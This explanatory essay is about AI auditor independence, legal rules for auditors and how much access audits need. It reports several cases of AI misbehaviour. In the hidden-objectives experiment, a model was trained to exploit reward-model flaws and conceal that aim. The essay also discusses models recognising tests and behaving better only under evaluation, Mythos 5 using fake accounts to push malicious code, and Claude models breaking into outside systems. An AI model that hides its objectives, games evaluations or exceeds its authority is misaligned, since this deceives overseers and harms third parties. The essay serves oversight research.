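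The PCAOB also enforced less in 2025. It took 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from the published figures alone whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. A similar board for AI auditors could make the difference easier to see by publishing how it selects audits to inspect and which draft findings it withdrew.

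### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The auditee shops for a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right expertise |
| Pooled or public funding | The auditee controls the auditor's income | The fund may pay too little for thorough work |
| Cooling-off periods | Individuals favour a past or future employer | Their firm still wants next year's fee |
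| Disclosure of fees and ties | Readers don't know about the conflict | The conflict remains |
| Re-audits | Nobody notices false or careless reports | The second auditor may be lenient too |
| Accreditation | Unqualified people sell audits | Qualified people may still want to please the client |

Duflo and colleagues explain why some of these reforms may fail on their own. If auditors get higher fees without rechecks, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the auditee. If a regulator rechecks reports but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the work will skip some of it.

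Accreditation and disclosure are probably the easiest to introduce, because the auditee still chooses and pays the auditor. For the same reason, they do the least to reduce the conflict of interest.

### New laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One requires auditors to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) and covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The public registry will list each auditor's qualifications and the standards it applies.

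Registered auditors must follow several independence rules:

- They can't take on an audit if they have a financial, business or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee from the auditee does not count as such a tie by itself.
- They can't audit their own work, such as a control they designed.
- An individual can't seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit.
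- A firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

California's AB 1405 originally banned auditors from joining an auditee for 12 months after an audit (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025). The enacted law has no such ban, so an auditor could start job talks with an auditee within days of finishing a favourable report on it. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

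The auditor must tell the auditee what the audit left out and where evidence was missing, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The agency may investigate after a complaint and can remove an auditor from the registry, but the law doesn't require it to carry out routine inspections of auditors' work like the PCAOB's. New York's experience with hiring tools suggests that complaints will be rare, particularly if few people outside the auditee see the reports.

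The companion law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a more selective status for auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating them "independent verification organizations". The company under assessment may pay these organizations market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The organizations must report each year any changes in funding that affect their independence. The law doesn't require any company to hire one.

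An earlier version would have given developers more reason to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. This presumption would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

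Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend a law. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified in support of the two California bills.

### Who counts as independent under the White House accord

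The six companies that signed the White House accord must hire outside auditors by the end of December, but the accord doesn't define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks.

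Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business. Her criticism of the accord's wording is still sound, and California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work would address her first example. Her support for accreditation deserves more caution, because accreditation could also keep out Schellman's competitors.

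California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Anthropic's proposal that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and that individual reviewers should be free of major conflicts. Evaluators could also publish their concerns, apart from confidential information, so it would be harder for a developer to soften a report. But the quoted passage doesn't explain whether a large annual fee would count as a financial interest.

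### Making auditing a profession

People in the field disagree about how to decide who is qualified to audit AI. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is based on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, evaluation, standards and training. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each.

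They generally supported certifying individual auditors and accrediting the organisations they work for, but disagreed about who should do it. Some also worried that standards would limit audits to whatever the standards mentioned. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, since an auditor of bank models needs different knowledge from an auditor of social media. They also want the profession to develop a strong ethical culture, because formal rules can't cover everything.

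The study also defines "third-party" more strictly than most laws do. It classes auditors as second-party if they have a contract with the auditee, and as third-party only if they don't. By that definition, most of what companies call third-party AI auditing is second-party.

Fifteen interviews can identify disagreements, but they can't show whether certified auditors do better work. Experience in other fields suggests that credentials aren't enough to ensure good audits. Gujarat's auditors had certificates and degrees but still reported polluting plants as clean. In the United States, PCAOB inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

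### Would strict rules shut out the experts?

The main argument against strict independence rules is that AI already has too few auditors. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told California legislators that the field lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. If the law excluded everyone who has worked for a frontier developer or owns shares in one, the remaining auditors might be independent but miss a serious fault.

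The cost of registration could also shut people out. California's agency estimated that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the legislature could pay part of the cost. But if 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford far more easily than a small group of specialists.

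The objection is stronger against a blanket ban on former employees than against rules like California's. A safety engineer who left OpenAI last month can't help audit her old work there for a year, but that rule doesn't stop her from auditing Google. If she still owned OpenAI shares, the general rule on financial ties might be a problem for the Google audit, since she could profit from a bad report on Google.

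The Gujarat experiment also suggests that regulators can improve audits without excluding many auditors. The same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the company being audited assigned and paid them, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. But these firms already knew how to measure pollution, whereas an accountant won't quickly learn to test a frontier model, even with better incentives.

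While experts are scarce, developers could keep choosing their main auditor, and a public body could choose and pay a small second team to repeat part of the work. The team could rerun a sample of the tests and read the interview notes behind the most important judgements. Its members should have to wait a year before working for the developer or the main auditor, because in such a small field they would probably be hoping for a job with one of them.

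## How much access an audit needs and how long its findings last

Even an auditor with no stake in the result can produce findings that are wrong or soon out of date. The auditee may give too little access, or change the system a week after the audit. The most capable models may also detect that they are being tested, so a good test result may not predict how they behave in use.

### What outputs alone can show

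Suppose a regulator tests whether the résumé tool treats women's names worse than men's by submitting 1,000 résumés twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The tool passes 330 under both names, 70 only under the man's name and 30 only under the woman's. If names made no difference, the 100 disagreements would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 is four standard deviations above the expected 50. A split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The regulator has shown, without seeing any code, that names affect the result, even though the impact ratio (360 divided by 400, or 0.9) looks acceptable.

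*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* proposes treating audits as hypothesis tests like this one. The law sets the test's starting presumption, and therefore which side carries the burden of proof. The burden matters most when there is little evidence. If the regulator found only ten disagreements, seven of them against women, a tool that ignored names would produce that many or more against women about 17% of the time. That evidence is too weak for a regulator to prove bias or for a vendor to prove its absence, so whichever side had the burden would fail.

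The paper also argues that starting with outputs is practical because the same test still works after a vendor rebuilds its model. But auditors can't tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The paper therefore proposes defining the legal question first and adding only the access needed to answer it.

Casper and colleagues think that seeing only a model's outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit, and their argument is strongest for claims that a system will almost never do something. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of seeing it. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer. Training records and the developer's own test results can also help the auditor decide where to look. Casper and colleagues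 suggest protecting trade secrets by having auditors work on the developer's premises or through software that runs their analyses without releasing the weights.

Output tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

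### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a bad objective and asked other researchers to find it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws. It began to exploit others too, which suggested it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it to hide this aim when users asked about it.

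Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often label. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

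The experiment is good evidence that deep access can help, but weak evidence about how much. Only one team had to work from outputs, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

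### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show how access works when nobody knows the right answer in advance. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims the company did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

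Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

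One can consistently accept the conclusion and reject the argument for it. A hospital might rightly expect few deaths from a poorly tested triage model because it is used on only ten patients a day. That reason for confidence disappears once the model is used on a thousand a day. Likewise, a model's limited ability is reassuring only until the developer trains a more capable one.

METR had already given a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had drawn on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

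The autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

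Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only estimate within a wide range how much faster the company was improving its models. It concluded that improvement on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Growth on the main benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

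The non-public material changed how Anthropic's own claim looked. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

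In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

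Cotra (2026) explains the drawback of such redactions in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal view from someone who works on METR's investigations. Cotra argues that outside scientists have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should be able to see enough evidence to form their own judgement. Otherwise, they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Anthropic's reason for redacting is also serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. A second team with the same access could check the first team's work without publishing anything, though the public would then have to trust both teams.

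Access is improving faster than publication. According to the Japanese news report *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and would have no veto over METR's risk analysis.

### When a finding expires

Even an auditor with complete access can describe a system only as it was during the audit. If the résumé tool's vendor changes the model every two months, a yearly audit covers the version in use for about two months of the year.

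A model's behavior can change a lot between versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to instructions to reason step by step. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 improved at the task over the same period. A buyer who knew only that a product "used GPT-4" could not have predicted these changes.

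One precaution is to state when and to what a finding applies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives a one-month assessment window. In its 2025 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic instead argued that the low-risk finding also covered future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This avoids a new audit after every trivial update, but someone other than the developer should confirm that a new model falls within the scope.

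Another precaution is to let certain events trigger a review. EU data protection law, for example, requires a new impact assessment when the risk from data processing changes, and Canada's rules for automated government decisions call for an update when the system changes. An employer could write similar triggers into its contract with the résumé tool's vendor:

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
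|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Every test result | The matched-name test and the impact ratios |
| The employer tells the tool to prefer local applicants | Selection rates by group | The ratios, on recent applications |
| The tool starts reading applicants' social media | Findings on privacy and fairness | A review of the new data, then all the tests |
| Recruiters interview the top 20 applicants instead of the top 50 | The ratio at the old cut-off | A new calculation from existing scores |

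The last check takes minutes, so a trigger doesn't have to lead to a full audit. But triggers work only for changes that somebody notices. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. The company then retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account. A contract clause about model updates would not have caught the gap.

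Continuous monitoring can catch unannounced changes, including changes in who applies. The difficulty is deciding when to raise an alarm. Suppose the employer compares men's and women's selection rates every week and investigates any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Over a year of 52 independent checks, a perfectly fair tool has a 93% chance of causing at least one false alarm:

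1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93

With a threshold of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 5%, but real problems become harder to detect. If 500 men and 500 women apply each week and the women's selection rate drops from 40% to 34% while the men's stays at 40%, the stricter check has only about a 9% chance of detecting the drop in any one week. Pooling four weeks of applications raises that chance to roughly 74%. Small employers might need a year to collect that many applications, so they would do better to rely on triggers and retest at fixed intervals, such as the quarterly retests in AIUC-1.

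Vadlamani and colleagues add that a company may have to correct a live system faster than it can retrain the model. For example, an employer could switch off the ranking and let recruiters read applications in random order until the vendor finds the fault.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the case as an example of how companies can manipulate benchmarks. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often have unusual features, such as a conveniently exposed password or a company that doesn't exist.

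Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a simple calculation shows how much it could weaken a clean result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, its overall rate of misbehaviour in testing is 0.04%, and the chance of a clean run is

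(1 − 0.0004)^1000 ≈ 0.67

The clean run's weight as evidence falls from almost 1 to about 0.2 on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, the tester would need about 7,500 clean trials instead of 299, and would also have to assume that the 4% of trials the system did not recognize as tests were typical of real use.

This is close to the worst case. A model that considers the possibility of a test may still conclude that it is in real use, or behave the same way regardless. Frequent suspicion of tests is therefore not evidence that a model misbehaves outside them, but it does make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

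Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. Better training would probably make the newer models safer in use too, whereas greater awareness might improve their behaviour only in tests.

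METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic listed evaluation awareness among the limitations of its risk assessment. Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic, but they also need evidence that is less affected by evaluation awareness.

To check whether recognising a test improves a model's behaviour, researchers can look for internal activity associated with that recognition, weaken it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found more misbehaviour in some cases. The method needs white-box access, and a model without that activity may still recognise tests in a way the researchers haven't identified.

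Training records can help explain a good score. If a developer trained a model on hundreds of exercises resembling the auditor's test, the model may have learned to pass that kind of exercise and little else. Cotra notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether this has happened with the alignment benchmarks companies report.

Incident data records what models actually did, often when nobody was testing their alignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems. While gathering material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other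 case as serious. The fourth case is a good argument for giving outsiders access, because Anthropic discovered the gap in its own search while preparing for METR.

These incidents also show that suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. The operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that thinks real companies are part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse.

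### What ordinary systems need

Most hiring tools and hospital models only turn records into scores and cannot detect that they are being tested. Their vendors could still treat a known auditor's account differently, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to run differently during emissions tests, so an auditor should sometimes use an ordinary customer's account. A tool built on a language model might itself detect that a batch of résumés looks artificial.

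For these systems, records of what happened are usually more useful than model weights. The Michigan researchers discovered how poorly Epic's sepsis model worked by comparing its scores with patients' records, without examining the model's internals. An auditor of the résumé tool needs the applications, the scores, the recruiters' decisions and the dates of any changes the vendor made. The employer holds some of these records and the vendor holds the rest, so their contract should require both to provide them. If the ratios are poor, an engineer may need to look inside the tool to find the cause.

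### How to find out how much access is enough

Researchers could repeat the hidden-objective experiment on a larger scale by preparing several models, some with planted faults and some without, and randomly assigning 60 teams to four kinds of access: outputs only, outputs and weights, outputs and training records, or all three. With 15 teams in each group, a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 80% would be clear (its standard error would be about 16 percentage points), but a rise from 30% to 40% would not. The models without faults are needed to measure false alarms, which may also increase when teams have more material to search.

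Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so auditors should also measure the value of access in real audits. METR could record its estimate of a risk after reading the public report, after reading the private one, and after conducting interviews and examining internal data. It could publish all three estimates even if Anthropic redacted the evidence behind them. If the three estimates rarely differed much across many audits, developers could reasonably offer less access. If the private material regularly made METR more worried, as it did with Anthropic's monitoring, regulators should give little weight to audits based only on public documents.
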